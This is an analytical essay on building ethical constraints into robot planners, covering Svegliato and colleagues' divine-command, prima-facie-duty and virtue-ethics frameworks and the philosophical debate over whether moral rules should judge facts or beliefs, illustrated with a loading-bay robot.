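The solver uses the linear programme described earlier, with states in place of beliefs, so its unknowns are the occupancy measures x(s, a). Svegliato and colleagues rewrite the moral principle as a condition on these measures and add it to the programme. If the condition is linear in x, as it is for the three frameworks below, standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can find the best permitted policy. Svegliato and colleagues expect that theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear conditions, which make the programme harder to solve.

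An older design, the ethical governor, filters actions one at a time, as a shield does. Svegliato and colleagues object that it does not look ahead. It might let a robot drive down a narrow aisle where people block the only exit, and then forbid every remaining action. A planner that includes the constraint from the start would not enter the aisle.

Other researchers have used the same general form with different constraints. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a formula in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

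### Why not put ethics in the reward?

Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons against subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unethical act. The first is that a small change in the reward can cause a large change in behaviour. A robot that gets a reward of 10 for entering will drive at a person it can see if the penalty is 9, but take the detour if the penalty is 11.

Their second reason is that a single reward function combines quantities with no common unit, such as seconds of delay and danger to pedestrians. *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*, a short 2020 paper in which they first proposed the design, adds that combining these quantities involves unstated value judgements. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) similarly argues that single rewards obscure moral trade-offs and encourage agents to exploit the measure.

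These arguments are mainly about what designers can get right. In a finite problem where the agent sees the state, a large enough penalty has the same effect as an absolute ban, but the designer may not know how large it has to be. When the designer sets a limit on expected harm, that limit also determines an exchange rate between harm and reward, such as the 22.9 per collision calculated earlier for the loading bay.

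### Divine command theory

Divine command theory holds that an act is right or wrong because a divine being commands or forbids it. The ethical context is a set F of forbidden states, and a policy is moral if it never takes an action that could lead to one:

T(f | s, π(s)) = 0 for every state s and every f in F

In the linear programme, this becomes T(f | s, a) x(s, a) = 0 for every state s, action a and forbidden state f. If action a has any chance of leading from s to a forbidden state, x(s, a) must be zero. The planner can get the same result by deleting those state-action pairs from the model before planning.

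Suppose "collision" is a forbidden state at the loading bay. The robot may then enter an empty bay but not an occupied one. However, if there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone will step into an empty bay as the robot drives through, the rule forbids the robot from entering, just as it would if a collision were certain.

Svegliato and colleagues say that all their frameworks are simplified and may not capture every nuance of the theories. This one keeps very little of its theory. The test works the same way no matter who wrote the list of forbidden states, so it would suit any theory with absolute prohibitions. It also cannot directly express a positive command, such as "help the injured". A designer would have to turn the command into a ban on states in which the agent has failed to obey it.

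### Prima facie duties

The philosopher W. D. Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that these can conflict. The ethical context for this theory has a set of duties Δ, a penalty φ(δ, s) for neglecting duty δ in state s, and a tolerance τ. If Δₛ′ is the set of duties that the agent neglects in state s′, the expected total penalty from state s is

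J(s) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, π(s)) [ Σ φ(δ, s′) + J(s′) ]

where the inner sum covers the duties in Δₛ′. A policy is moral if the average of J over the possible starting states is at most τ. This is an expected-cost limit, with neglected duties as the cost.

Suppose that the robot neglects a duty of care, with a penalty of 20, if it drives into an occupied bay. It neglects a duty of promptness, with a penalty of 2, if it takes the detour. Entering an empty bay neglects neither. If the robot always takes the detour when the bay is occupied, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. With τ = 1, this leaves 0.6 unused, and the robot can earn more by using it. The best permitted policy drives at the person in one out of every six cases in which the robot sees one:

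0.2 × (1/6 × 20 + 5/6 × 2) = 1

The robot does this even with perfect sensors, so an expected-cost limit can permit reckless behavior when there is no uncertainty about the state. Lowering τ to 0.4 prevents this behavior. If τ is below 0.4 and the robot must either enter or take the detour, no policy satisfies the limit.

Ross gave duties no fixed weights and left conflicts between them to judgement in each case, whereas the framework fixes every penalty in advance. The framework also lets an agent neglect a duty merely to finish its task sooner, as long as the total penalty stays within the tolerance. In Ross's theory, only a weightier duty can justify neglecting a duty.

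The solver's constraint also does not match the principle. The formula for J counts every penalty in full, but the constraint uses discounted occupancy measures. With γ = 0.9, a penalty after ten steps counts for 35 percent of its size. A policy can therefore satisfy the constraint and still exceed the principle's tolerance.

### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethics judges an act by whether a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in a similar situation. The ethical context is a set M of moral trajectories, which are records of the states that a moral exemplar was in and the actions they took. The alignment function α(s, a) is true if at least one trajectory contains action a in state s. A policy is moral if

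α(s, π(s)) is true for every state s

At the loading bay, the trajectories might show a careful driver entering when the bay was empty and taking the detour when it was occupied. The robot would then have to do the same. If the driver never encountered an occupied bay, the robot would have no permitted action when the bay was occupied.

This test requires an exact match, while the theory is about similar situations. The test also checks one state-action pair at a time, so an agent can follow one exemplar to a state that both exemplars reach and then follow the other. This may produce a journey that neither exemplar would have made.

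In the linear programme, the constraint sets x(s, a) to zero for every pair that is not in the trajectories. Svegliato and colleagues write this as x(s, a) ≤ 1 for permitted pairs and x(s, a) ≤ 0 for the rest. The upper limit of 1 is harmless if x is first multiplied by 1 − γ, but without that scaling it could rule out staying at the goal. Since x is zero in any state the agent cannot reach, the solver checks only the states it might reach, whereas the written principle covers every state.

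This matters especially for virtue, because a person's character includes what they would do in situations that never arise. Ghasemi and Crowley describe virtues as stable habits that last when incentives, partners or contexts change, and they criticise rule-based methods because these secure compliance without forming such habits. The same criticism applies to a list of approved actions.

One alternative Ghasemi and Crowley discuss is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its expected reward minus λL, where L measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from those of a virtuous template and λ sets the weight of this penalty. In a simple game inspired by *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border inspector, a larger λ made the agent choose the honest action more often. But this method puts ethics back into the objective, and Ghasemi and Crowley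 leave open whether such methods can avoid reducing all moral guidance to a single reward.

### Prices for a simulated car

Svegliato and colleagues tested the three frameworks on a simulated car that has to cross a city as quickly as possible. The speed limits are 25 miles per hour on city streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. After the car turns onto a road, it observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2). It then chooses a low speed (10 below the limit), a normal speed (at the limit) or a high speed (10 above the limit).

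Under divine command theory, the forbidden states are either just the "hazardous" ones, where the car drives at high speed, or also the "inconsiderate" ones, where it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic. Under prima facie duties, the car neglects careful operation in any hazardous or inconsiderate state, and neglects smooth operation if it drives slowly in light traffic. Under virtue ethics, cautious exemplars drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. Proactive exemplars avoid highways and places with many students.

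The table shows the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best unrestricted policy. The reward depends on travel time, so the percentage is roughly the extra time the car needs.

| Framework | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divine command theory | hazardous states | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Divine command theory | hazardous and inconsiderate states | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
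| Prima facie duties | tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Prima facie duties | tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Virtue ethics | cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Virtue ethics | cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The second row for divine command theory and the first for virtue ethics are identical because both lead to the same driving. If a car may not drive fast, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, the best it can do is drive at normal speed in light traffic and slowly in heavy traffic, as the cautious exemplars do. How much the car gives up by following the ethical rules therefore depends on the data in the ethical context at least as much as on the theory.

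In the last row, the price of morality rises in all three tasks, and from 22.35 to 94.43 percent in the second. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, which permits an action if any trajectory contains it. Adding trajectories can therefore only permit more actions, which cannot raise the price. Every exemplar in this setting was probably both cautious and proactive, so the car had to meet both conditions. That would fit the route that Svegliato and colleagues illustrate, on which the car avoids the highway and uses five roads instead of three.

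On the same route, the car with a tolerance of 9 uses some of its allowance on the first road. It sometimes drives above the speed limit there in light traffic, and it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic.

These figures come from three tasks in one invented city. They measure how much slower the car becomes, not how many people it would otherwise have hurt, because the model contains no collisions. The forbidden states are combinations of speed and traffic, and the car can always choose a permitted speed. If the model gave every road a small chance of collision, a car under divine command theory could not drive on any of them. The 2020 paper demonstrates prima facie duties with a library robot that should be quiet and keep its distance from people. Following these duties makes the robot's route longer and its performance on the task 15.2 percent worse.

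### A test with seven developers

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the car. The experts knew about MDPs but had no experience in ethics. The car was allowed to drive at high speed in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic at most once per trip on average, and never at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert programmed the car twice, in random order, once by changing the reward function and once by filling in the ethical context for prima facie duties.

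With the ethical framework, all seven produced a policy that met the requirements and was as fast as the requirements allowed. With the reward function, most did not. Some cars were faster but broke the rules too often, while others were slower than necessary. Development took a mean of 24 minutes with the framework and 45 minutes with the reward function.

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the framework. "At most once per trip on average" limits an expected total, which is the kind of limit the tolerance in prima facie duties expresses. The best policy under such a limit may have to randomise, and no change to the reward can force an agent to do that. A requirement such as "slow down near schools unless the delay becomes very long" might have given a different result. Seven people are also too few to estimate the difference in time precisely. The study supports the claim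 that developers make fewer mistakes with a separate constraint when it has the right form. It did not test whether they could choose a suitable theory or suitable penalties.

### Moral communities

None of the three frameworks represents the interests of other people directly. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) adds these interests through a moral community, the set of beings whose welfare counts. For each member i that the designer chooses to model, the ethical context contains a set of states Sᵢ and a value function Vᵢ, which measures how well off the member is in each state.

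Two further functions connect the agent to the members. The correspondence function pᵢ(sᵢ | s) gives the probability that member i is in state sᵢ when the agent is in state s. The impact function fᵢ gives the probability that a change in the agent's state will cause a particular change in the member's state. Together they give the member's expected value now, V̂ᵢ(s), and after the agent takes action a, V̌ᵢ(s, a). The paper uses these in two principles:

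- The Golden Rule permits an action if it lowers no member's expected value by more than a tolerance: V̂ᵢ(s) − V̌ᵢ(s, a) ≤ τ for every i.
- Act utilitarianism permits an action if the sum Σᵢ V̌ᵢ(s, a) is within τ of the highest sum that any action could achieve.

A third principle, based on John Rawls's veil of ignorance, requires the agent to be about as well off as others whose situation differs only in the features the veil hides. For example, if the veil hides which lane the agent is in, the agent's value must be within τ of the value of a similar car in the other lane.

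Nashed and colleagues tested these principles on cars merging from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can continue or let another car in. Without any principle, it always continues. Under act utilitarianism, it always gives way if the tolerance τ is below 1.8, sometimes gives way between 1.8 and 3.8, and always continues above that. Under the Golden Rule, it sometimes gives way if τ is below 0.48 and otherwise always continues. Under the veil of ignorance, no policy is permitted until τ reaches a threshold between 1.5 and 1.78, depending on which features the veil covers.

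Act utilitarianism always permits some policy, because some action always has the highest sum, even if every action is bad. Nashed and colleagues see an advantage in principles that can rule out every policy. When they added a risk of accidents to the merging task, the Golden Rule permitted no policy if τ was below 0.5. A developer would know from this result that every option was too dangerous in at least one state.

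They also replaced the correspondence functions with uniform probabilities, so that the agent had no information about where the other cars were. Act utilitarianism then never produced a policy of always giving way, and the Golden Rule permitted nothing until τ reached 60. When they made the impact functions uniform instead, the car always continued at every tolerance under both principles. Every action then had the same expected effect on the other cars, so act utilitarianism did not favor giving way.

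Moral communities therefore allow for uncertainty only about other agents, and the agent's own state determines the probabilities. Suppose the robot's state leaves out whether a worker is in the bay, and the correspondence function gives a probability of 0.2 that one is. If a collision lowers the worker's value by 100, entering lowers the worker's expected value by 20, and the Golden Rule forbids it for any τ below 20. An "empty" report from a camera would not change that probability unless the designer made the report part of the robot's state.

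### Where the agent has to know the state

The assumption that the agent sees its own state appears in almost every definition:

| Definition | What it assumes |
| --- | --- |
| Policy, π(s) | The agent knows s whenever it acts. |
| Occupancy measure, x(s, a) | The agent can behave differently in any two states, so it can always tell them apart. |
| Divine command theory | The agent knows which state it is acting from, and so whether an action could reach a forbidden state. |
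| Prima facie duties | The agent can choose which duties to neglect according to the true state. |
| Virtue ethics | The agent knows whether it is in a state that an exemplar was in, and the record of the exemplar's states is correct. |
| Price of morality | Both policies in the comparison belong to an agent that sees the state. |
| Moral communities | The agent knows its own state, which fixes the probabilities for everyone else's. |

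At the loading bay, the linear programme for divine command theory gives x(empty, enter) = 0.8 and x(occupied, detour) = 0.2. A robot with a noisy camera cannot carry out this plan because it cannot be sure which state it is in. It has a belief of 0.2 that someone is in the bay, and the rule permits entering if the bay is empty and forbids it if someone is there.

The same assumption holds in the experiments. The simulated car does not know how heavy the traffic on a road is until it turns onto it, but then it observes the traffic directly and without error. The figures in the table and the results of the user study therefore do not apply to a car that sometimes mistakes heavy traffic for light. Morality.js, the researchers' software library, stores the forbidden states for divine command theory as a list of state numbers, and the example on npm's *morality* page forbids states 0, 4 and 10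 of a small grid. Svegliato and colleagues mention in both their 2020 and 2021 papers that a POMDP could serve as the decision-making model, but they define all three moral principles on states.

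## Should a moral rule look at the facts or at the agent's beliefs?

Suppose the loading bay robot gets one "empty" report, drives in and hits a person the camera missed. The robot did the wrong thing judged by the facts, but it may have done the right thing judged by its belief, which put the probability that a person was there at only 0.042. Moral philosophers have argued about such cases for more than a century, and anyone who rewrites a rule about states as a rule about beliefs has to decide which standard the rule should use.

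### Three senses of "ought"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sort the positions by what each one makes rightness depend on:

- **The facts.** The right act is the one that is best in light of all the facts, known or unknown. This view is called objectivism. G. E. Moore held it in *Ethics* (1912), and Peter Graham defended it in 2010.
- **The agent's beliefs.** The right act is the one that is best if things are as the agent actually believes. This is subjectivism. H. A. Prichard argued for it in 1932 and persuaded W. D. Ross, who had earlier been an objectivist.
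- **The evidence.** The right act is the one that is best given what the agent has reason to believe. Michael Zimmerman calls this prospectivism, and Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, also defends it.

At the loading bay, a rule can give different results depending on whether it applies to the robot's actual belief, the belief its evidence supports, or the facts. Suppose the rule forbids entering when the probability of a person is above 0.01. After one "empty" report, the robot that overrates its camera believes the probability is 0.0025, so the rule permits entry if it applies to that belief. The evidence supports a probability of 0.042, so the rule forbids entry if it applies to the evidence. If the rule applies to the facts, the result depends on whether someone is there.

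Authors use the labels differently. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, calls an act "subjectively right" if the agent ought to do it given what the agent has reason to believe, which is the evidence-based sense. Frank Jackson is hard to classify. Mason lists him as a prospectivist but notes that he starts from the agent's actual beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as rejecting objectivism without choosing between the other two views.

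### Acts that are best in no state

The best-known argument against objectivism is a case that Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint and three drugs to choose from. Drug A will relieve the condition without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Jackson's description has no numbers, but suppose a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000:

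| Drug | If B is the cure | If C is the cure | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 10 | −1,000 | −495 |
| C | −1,000 | 10 | −495 |

Jill should prescribe A, even though she knows that some other drug would be better. With these values, she should prescribe B only if she is more than 99.8 percent sure that it is the cure.

A case from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980) has the same structure. Parfit took it up, and *Ifs and Oughts* (Kolodny and MacFarlane, 2010) made it widely known. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. The rescuers can block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other, or leave both open, in which case one miner drowns. If the two locations are equally likely, blocking either shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking shaft A is better than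 leaving both open only if the probability that the miners are there is above 0.9.

Looking into the loading bay is another act of this kind. A robot that knew the state would never look, but looking first is the best plan when its belief is 0.2. A rule that permitted only actions that would be best in some possible state would therefore always forbid looking.

Choosing the action most likely to be best does not work, just as acting on the most likely state did not. Kolodny and MacFarlane give the example of a driver at a blind intersection on a country road. There is very probably no car coming, so speeding through is very probably the best act in light of all the facts, but the driver still ought to slow down.

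They quote Allan Gibbard's diagnosis that objective "oughts" give only a ranking of the options when the outcome is certain, whereas a decision under uncertainty also depends on how much better one option is than another. If the hazard at the intersection were a mud puddle, the ranking would not change, but the driver might be right to speed through. Similarly, if a puddle replaces the person in the loading bay, driving into it earns −1 instead of −100. The best action in each state is the same as before, but entering without looking is now worth 7.8 on average and is the best plan. Knowing the right action in every state is therefore not enough to determine the right action at a belief.

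### What objectivists reply

Some objectivists accept the surprising verdict. According to Mason, Fred Feldman describes a case like Jill's and insists that she ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact be best. Mason disagrees but concedes that the example alone is an appeal to intuition, not an argument.

Another defence, from Moore, is that people can be justified in saying things that turn out to be false, so an agent can be justified in saying "I ought to do this" when it is probably the best act. Kolodny and MacFarlane answer that this does not help with the miners, because the rescuers are certain that leaving both shafts open is not the best act.

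An objectivist can also say that wrongs differ in seriousness. Leaving both shafts open falls one life short of the best result, wherever the miners are. Blocking shaft A falls short by either nothing or ten lives, or five on average. A conscientious person would accept the certain small wrong to avoid the risk of a large one. Minimising the expected shortfall gives the same advice as maximising expected value, because the best result in each state does not depend on what the agent chooses. *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do and ought to try* proposes another compromise, in which people ought to do what has the best actual result but ought to try to do what has the best expected result.

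On either version, an objectivist and a prospectivist would give the robot the same rule, but they would disagree about whether it did something wrong if it looked carefully and still hit a person. Parfit thinks objective rightness comes first in moral theory but has little practical importance, because people can aim at the truth only by aiming at what the evidence supports.

Jackson argues against objectivism that a guide to action has to be present to the agent's mind. Mason objects that prospectivism, which bases its standard on what it is reasonable to believe, has the same problem, because an agent may not know which act is prospectively best. She cites Holly Smith's case of a doctor, Harry, who must choose among three treatments. He does not know the probabilities of their side effects, but he knows that the worst outcomes are losing the use of a foot, the left hand or the right hand,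 in increasing order of badness. A colleague tells him that the first treatment is not the prospectively best one. Harry still does not know which of the others is best, and the first treatment may be the sensible choice.

### When someone else knows more

Subjectivism has trouble explaining advice. Suppose a rescuer says, "I ought to leave both shafts open", and an adviser who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." If "ought" always depends on the rescuer's information, the adviser has said something false. If the rescuer is using a subjective "ought" and the adviser an objective one, both are right and they do not disagree.

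Kolodny and MacFarlane add a version with a second adviser, who does not know where the miners are but understands how the water will flow. This adviser knows that blocking shaft A will save nine miners for certain, while each of the other options will save either ten or none. "You ought to block shaft A" is good advice, but blocking shaft A is neither the best act given all the facts nor the best act given what the rescuer knows. More cases like this would require still more senses of "ought", which Jackson called an "annoying profusion of oughts".

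The miners case also raises a problem in logic. It seems true that if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A, and that if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. But they ought to block neither. Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that modus ponens, the inference from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", is not always valid. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using a more conventional theory of meaning, while other philosophers have proposed solutions that keep modus ponens.

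A designer can see the danger of conditioning rules on the state without settling the logic. "If the bay is occupied, take the detour" and "if the bay is empty, enter" can both be good rules for a robot that can see whether the bay is occupied. If the robot can't see this, it may still have to do something that neither rule mentions.

### Absolute prohibitions under risk

Kolodny and MacFarlane expect most moral theories to agree about the miners, including most theories based on duties or virtues. Agreement is harder when a theory contains an absolute prohibition, which no amount of benefit can outweigh. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) describes three ways to apply such a prohibition to an act that has only a probability p of being the forbidden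 kind.

- **Forbid the act whenever p is above 0.** Almost any act might break a promise that the agent has forgotten, so an absolute duty to keep promises would make almost everything wrong. At the loading bay, p never reaches 0 however many "empty" reports arrive, so the robot would always have to take the detour.
- **Forbid the act only when p is 1.** The prohibition then almost never applies. The robot could drive in after any number of "occupied" reports if the delivery were valuable enough.
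- **Forbid the act when p is above a threshold.** This avoids both extremes and is the same kind of rule as a per-belief limit.

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a problem for thresholds. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. The theory in question says it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally, but the skier may be causing the avalanche on purpose, and so may not be innocent. If the theory permits shooting when the chance of innocence is at most 5 percent, and this skier's chance is 4 percent, it permits the shot. A second skier, on another slope, threatens ten other people and also has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. The theory permits each shot, but someone who fires both has a 7.8 percent chance of killing at least one innocent person,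 which is over the threshold.

Risk adds up in the same way when the robot enters many bays under a per-belief limit. With a threshold of 0.05, the theory permits the robot to enter ten bays after one "empty" report for each, because each entry carries a risk of 0.042. Together, the ten entries carry a risk of 1 − (1 − 0.042)¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which the theory would forbid in a single act.

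Huemer's principle "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" says that if each of two acts is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, then doing both should be permissible. A theory that forbids punishing the innocent would seem to violate this principle when applied to courts. If courts convict only when guilt is 99 percent certain, 1,000 convictions at that level will almost certainly include an innocent person, so the theory would seem to forbid the whole system although it permits each verdict.

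### Replies to the accumulation problem

One reply is to apply the threshold to the total risk of everything the agent does, as a chance constraint does for a whole task. Whether the robot may enter one bay then depends on the risks it takes at others, so the principle about two rights no longer applies. But it is hard to decide which actions the total should include. If a limit of 0.05 covers a fleet of robots that together make a million entries, the risk of each entry has to be below about one in 20 million, which in practice forbids almost all risk.

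Deontologists can also refuse to add up risks to different people. On this view, a prohibition on killing protects each person separately, so the limit applies to the risk the agent imposes on each one. If ten different workers might be in the ten bays, none of them faces a risk above 4.2 percent and the robot may make all ten entries. If the same worker might be in the bay on ten separate deliveries, that worker's total risk is 35 percent and the robot has to stop earlier. This view fits the idea that every person can demand a justification for how others treat them, but it doesn't limit the number of people harmed. With 1,000 bays and 1,000 workers, the robot would hit about 42 people on average while respecting the limit for each of them.

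Christian Tarsney offers a third reply. His *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) develops a general theory of choice under moral uncertainty, and *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* (2018) applies a principle called stochastic dominance to constraints. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of moral value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose entering is right if the bay is empty, the detour is right if it is occupied, and hitting a person is a worse wrong than taking a needless detour. If the bay is occupied with probability p, the detour has probability p of being right and entering has probability 1 − p. When p is above 0.5, the detour dominates because it is more likely to be right and cannot lead to the worst result. When p is below 0.5, neither option dominates.

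This explains where a threshold could come from, but 0.5 is very lax. Dominance alone would not stop the robot from entering a bay blind at a risk of 0.2. Tarsney deals with accumulated risk by evaluating each act only within its own choice situation, so ten entries are ten separate choices. That is plausible for an agent that decides as it goes along, because once the robot has safely left one bay, the risk there is over and the next choice again has a risk of 0.042. A planner, however, compares whole policies before the robot moves. It treats "enter each of the ten bays after one 'empty' report" as a single option with a 35 percent chance of harm.

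Deontologists can also give up absolute prohibitions and keep the rest of their theory. Lazar argues in *Duty and Doubt* that they need their own decision theory and can adapt the standard one. In decision theory, "utility" only measures how strongly reasons support an outcome, so a deontologist can give much more weight to harming someone than to failing to help. Lazar rejects the usual argument for maximising expected utility, that it gives better results in the long run, because deontologists do not justify an act by the results of repeatedly acting that way.

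With finite weights, the accumulation problem disappears. If hitting a person counts as −100, each entry after an "empty" report has an expected value of 5.35 and ten entries have a total of 53.5, so the set is acceptable if each entry is. But a large enough benefit can justify almost any risk. If the delivery were worth more than 25, entering blind with a 0.2 probability of hitting a person would be better than the detour. An infinite weight would prevent that, but then any probability above zero would again decide the choice.

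Huemer also considers the doctrine of double effect, which in its absolute form forbids intending harm to the innocent but not causing it as a foreseen side effect. Agents may know their intentions for certain even when they do not know the results of their acts, so a rule against intending harm might be workable even if it allows no risk. Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be so sure of their intentions. Huemer adds that an agent may intend to harm someone without knowing whether that person is innocent, so applying the rule would still involve probabilities. The doctrine would not help at the loading bay, because the robot is trying to deliver a parcel and any collision would be a side effect, which the absolute prohibition does not cover.

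### Looking back from each possible outcome

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a procedure called hypothetical retrospection. Before acting, an agent imagines each way things might turn out and asks whether the decision would still seem right when looking back. The agent judges the decision by what it knew when deciding, so a bad outcome does not by itself make the decision wrong.

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, turn this into an algorithm. They compare every pair of plans and every outcome that each plan might have. For a given moral theory, there is negative retrospection about an outcome of one plan if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

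1. Did another plan have a possible outcome that is better according to the theory?
2. Was that other plan also expected to be better, before anyone knew the outcome?

A plan's non-acceptability is the sum, over the moral theories, of the probability that the plan will lead to an outcome with negative retrospection. (The paper's formula counts every objection to an outcome separately, but the paper's description and results fit this simpler count.) The algorithm chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability, so it always finds one, while the frameworks of Svegliato and colleagues may permit none.

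In the miners case, with a theory that counts lives saved, blocking shaft A has a non-acceptability of 0.5, because if all ten miners drown, leaving both shafts open would have been better and was expected to be. Leaving both open has a non-acceptability of 0. One miner drowns, and blocking the right shaft would have saved him, but the rescuers had no reason to expect blocking either shaft to do better. When the only theory is to maximise expected utility, the plan with the highest expected utility always has a non-acceptability of 0, because no other plan was expected to do better. The procedure therefore adds something mainly when several theories disagree.

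### The lost insulin

Kolker and colleagues build the procedure into a Multi-Moral Markov decision process, an MDP with a fixed number of steps and a set of moral theories. Each theory has its own way of recording what matters, such as a number for welfare or a yes-or-no value for breaking a rule. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories, and a higher-ranked theory overrides a lower one. The model excludes randomised policies, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

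The test case is an old dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he does not have permission to take it. In the simplest version, Hal needs to survive two hours and has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he takes the insulin, both live with probability 0.6, only Hal dies with probability 0.15, only Carla with probability 0.15, and both die with probability 0.1. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting.

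If we add an absolute rule against stealing, with the same rank as utility, and compare only these two plans, the procedure selects waiting. Waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84, the probability that Hal dies when stealing was expected to do better. Stealing has a non-acceptability of 1, because every outcome involves a theft that Hal could have avoided.

In the more detailed main experiment, Hal has to survive 200 minutes, with a 0.6 chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin. He may be caught on the way, has to search Carla's house, and can leave her money.

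| Moral theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hal's welfare and Carla's welfare, equal rank | steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's | waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked above Carla's | steals | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and no stealing, equal rank | steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and no stealing without compensation, equal rank; Carla's welfare below | steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

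Under the definitions that Kolker and colleagues give, the 0.109 of negative retrospection must come from outcomes in which Carla dies. They attribute it to outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but stealing is the best plan for Hal in expectation, so the outcomes for him can't produce negative retrospection. Carla's expected utility of −1.10 supports this explanation, since it suggests that she dies about 11 percent of the time.

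In this version, Hal steals even when the rule against stealing has equal rank. The rule adds only 0.128 to the non-acceptability of stealing, compared with 1 in the two-hour version, probably because Hal usually dies or is caught before he can take anything, and the procedure counts a theft only in outcomes where it happens. An absolute rule therefore has less influence when the forbidden act is less likely to succeed.

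Kolker and colleagues also say that compensation makes the theft easier to accept, since 0.147 is less than 0.237. But Carla's welfare also has a lower rank in the run with compensation, and with the same ranking and no rule about stealing, the figure is 0. Comparing the two runs therefore does not show the effect of compensation alone.

The loading bay example shows another weakness of the procedure. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine that will reach a patient in time only if the robot goes through the bay. Under one moral theory, only the worker who may be in the bay matters, and under another of equal rank, only the patient matters.

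| Plan | Worker hit | Medicine late | Non-acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enter without looking | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Look once; enter if "empty", otherwise detour | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Detour | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under this procedure, the robot drives in blind, and would even if the medicine were only for a headache. Each theory compares outcomes by its own standard, so the total does not reflect how much worse a collision is than a late delivery. As in the mud puddle example, a decision under uncertainty depends on such differences. Ranking the theories does not make the robot careful either. If the worker comes first, it always takes the detour, and if the patient comes first, it drives in blind. A single theory that weighed both people's interests would avoid these problems, but someone would have to choose the weights.

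The Multi-Moral MDP has uncertain outcomes but observed states. Hal always knows where he is and whether he has found the insulin. Carla either can or can't spare it, and he might find out which by asking her, but the model treats this as a chance outcome settled only after he takes it. The same approach at the loading bay would assign a 0.2 chance of a collision to entering, and the robot would have no hidden fact to check first.

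## How can each ethical framework be rewritten for beliefs?

An ethically compliant system, as Svegliato and colleagues define it, has a decision-making model, an ethical context and a moral principle. The model is easy to convert because a belief MDP is itself an MDP. Policies, the linear programme and the price of morality keep their form, with beliefs in place of states. The ethical context is harder because it contains forbidden states, penalties attached to states and records of what an exemplar did in each state. None of these specifies what a robot may do when it assigns a probability of 0.2 to being in a given state.

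Nashed's *Selected Publications* lists a 2024 conference paper on this subject, *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, by Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Russell. The versions below combine the 2021 definitions with the belief MDP and may differ from those in that paper.

The numbers are for a version of the loading bay in which the robot can look at most once and the reward excludes harm. Entering always earns 10, looking earns −1 and taking the detour earns 0. Driving at a person counts as one unit of harm. With no moral principle, the robot enters without looking and earns 10.

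### Forbidden states

For an agent that sees the state, the rule based on divine command theory forbids any action that could lead to a forbidden state. At a belief, an action has a probability of doing so:

h(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Σ_f T(f | s, a)

where f runs over the forbidden states. If "collision" is the forbidden state at the loading bay, h(b, enter) is simply p, the probability that a person is there.

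The zero-probability rule, the most literal translation, requires h(b, π(b)) = 0 at every belief the policy can reach. It permits an action only if the original rule permits it in every state with nonzero probability under the belief. A robot that has not ruled out "occupied" must therefore take the detour, whether or not it has looked.

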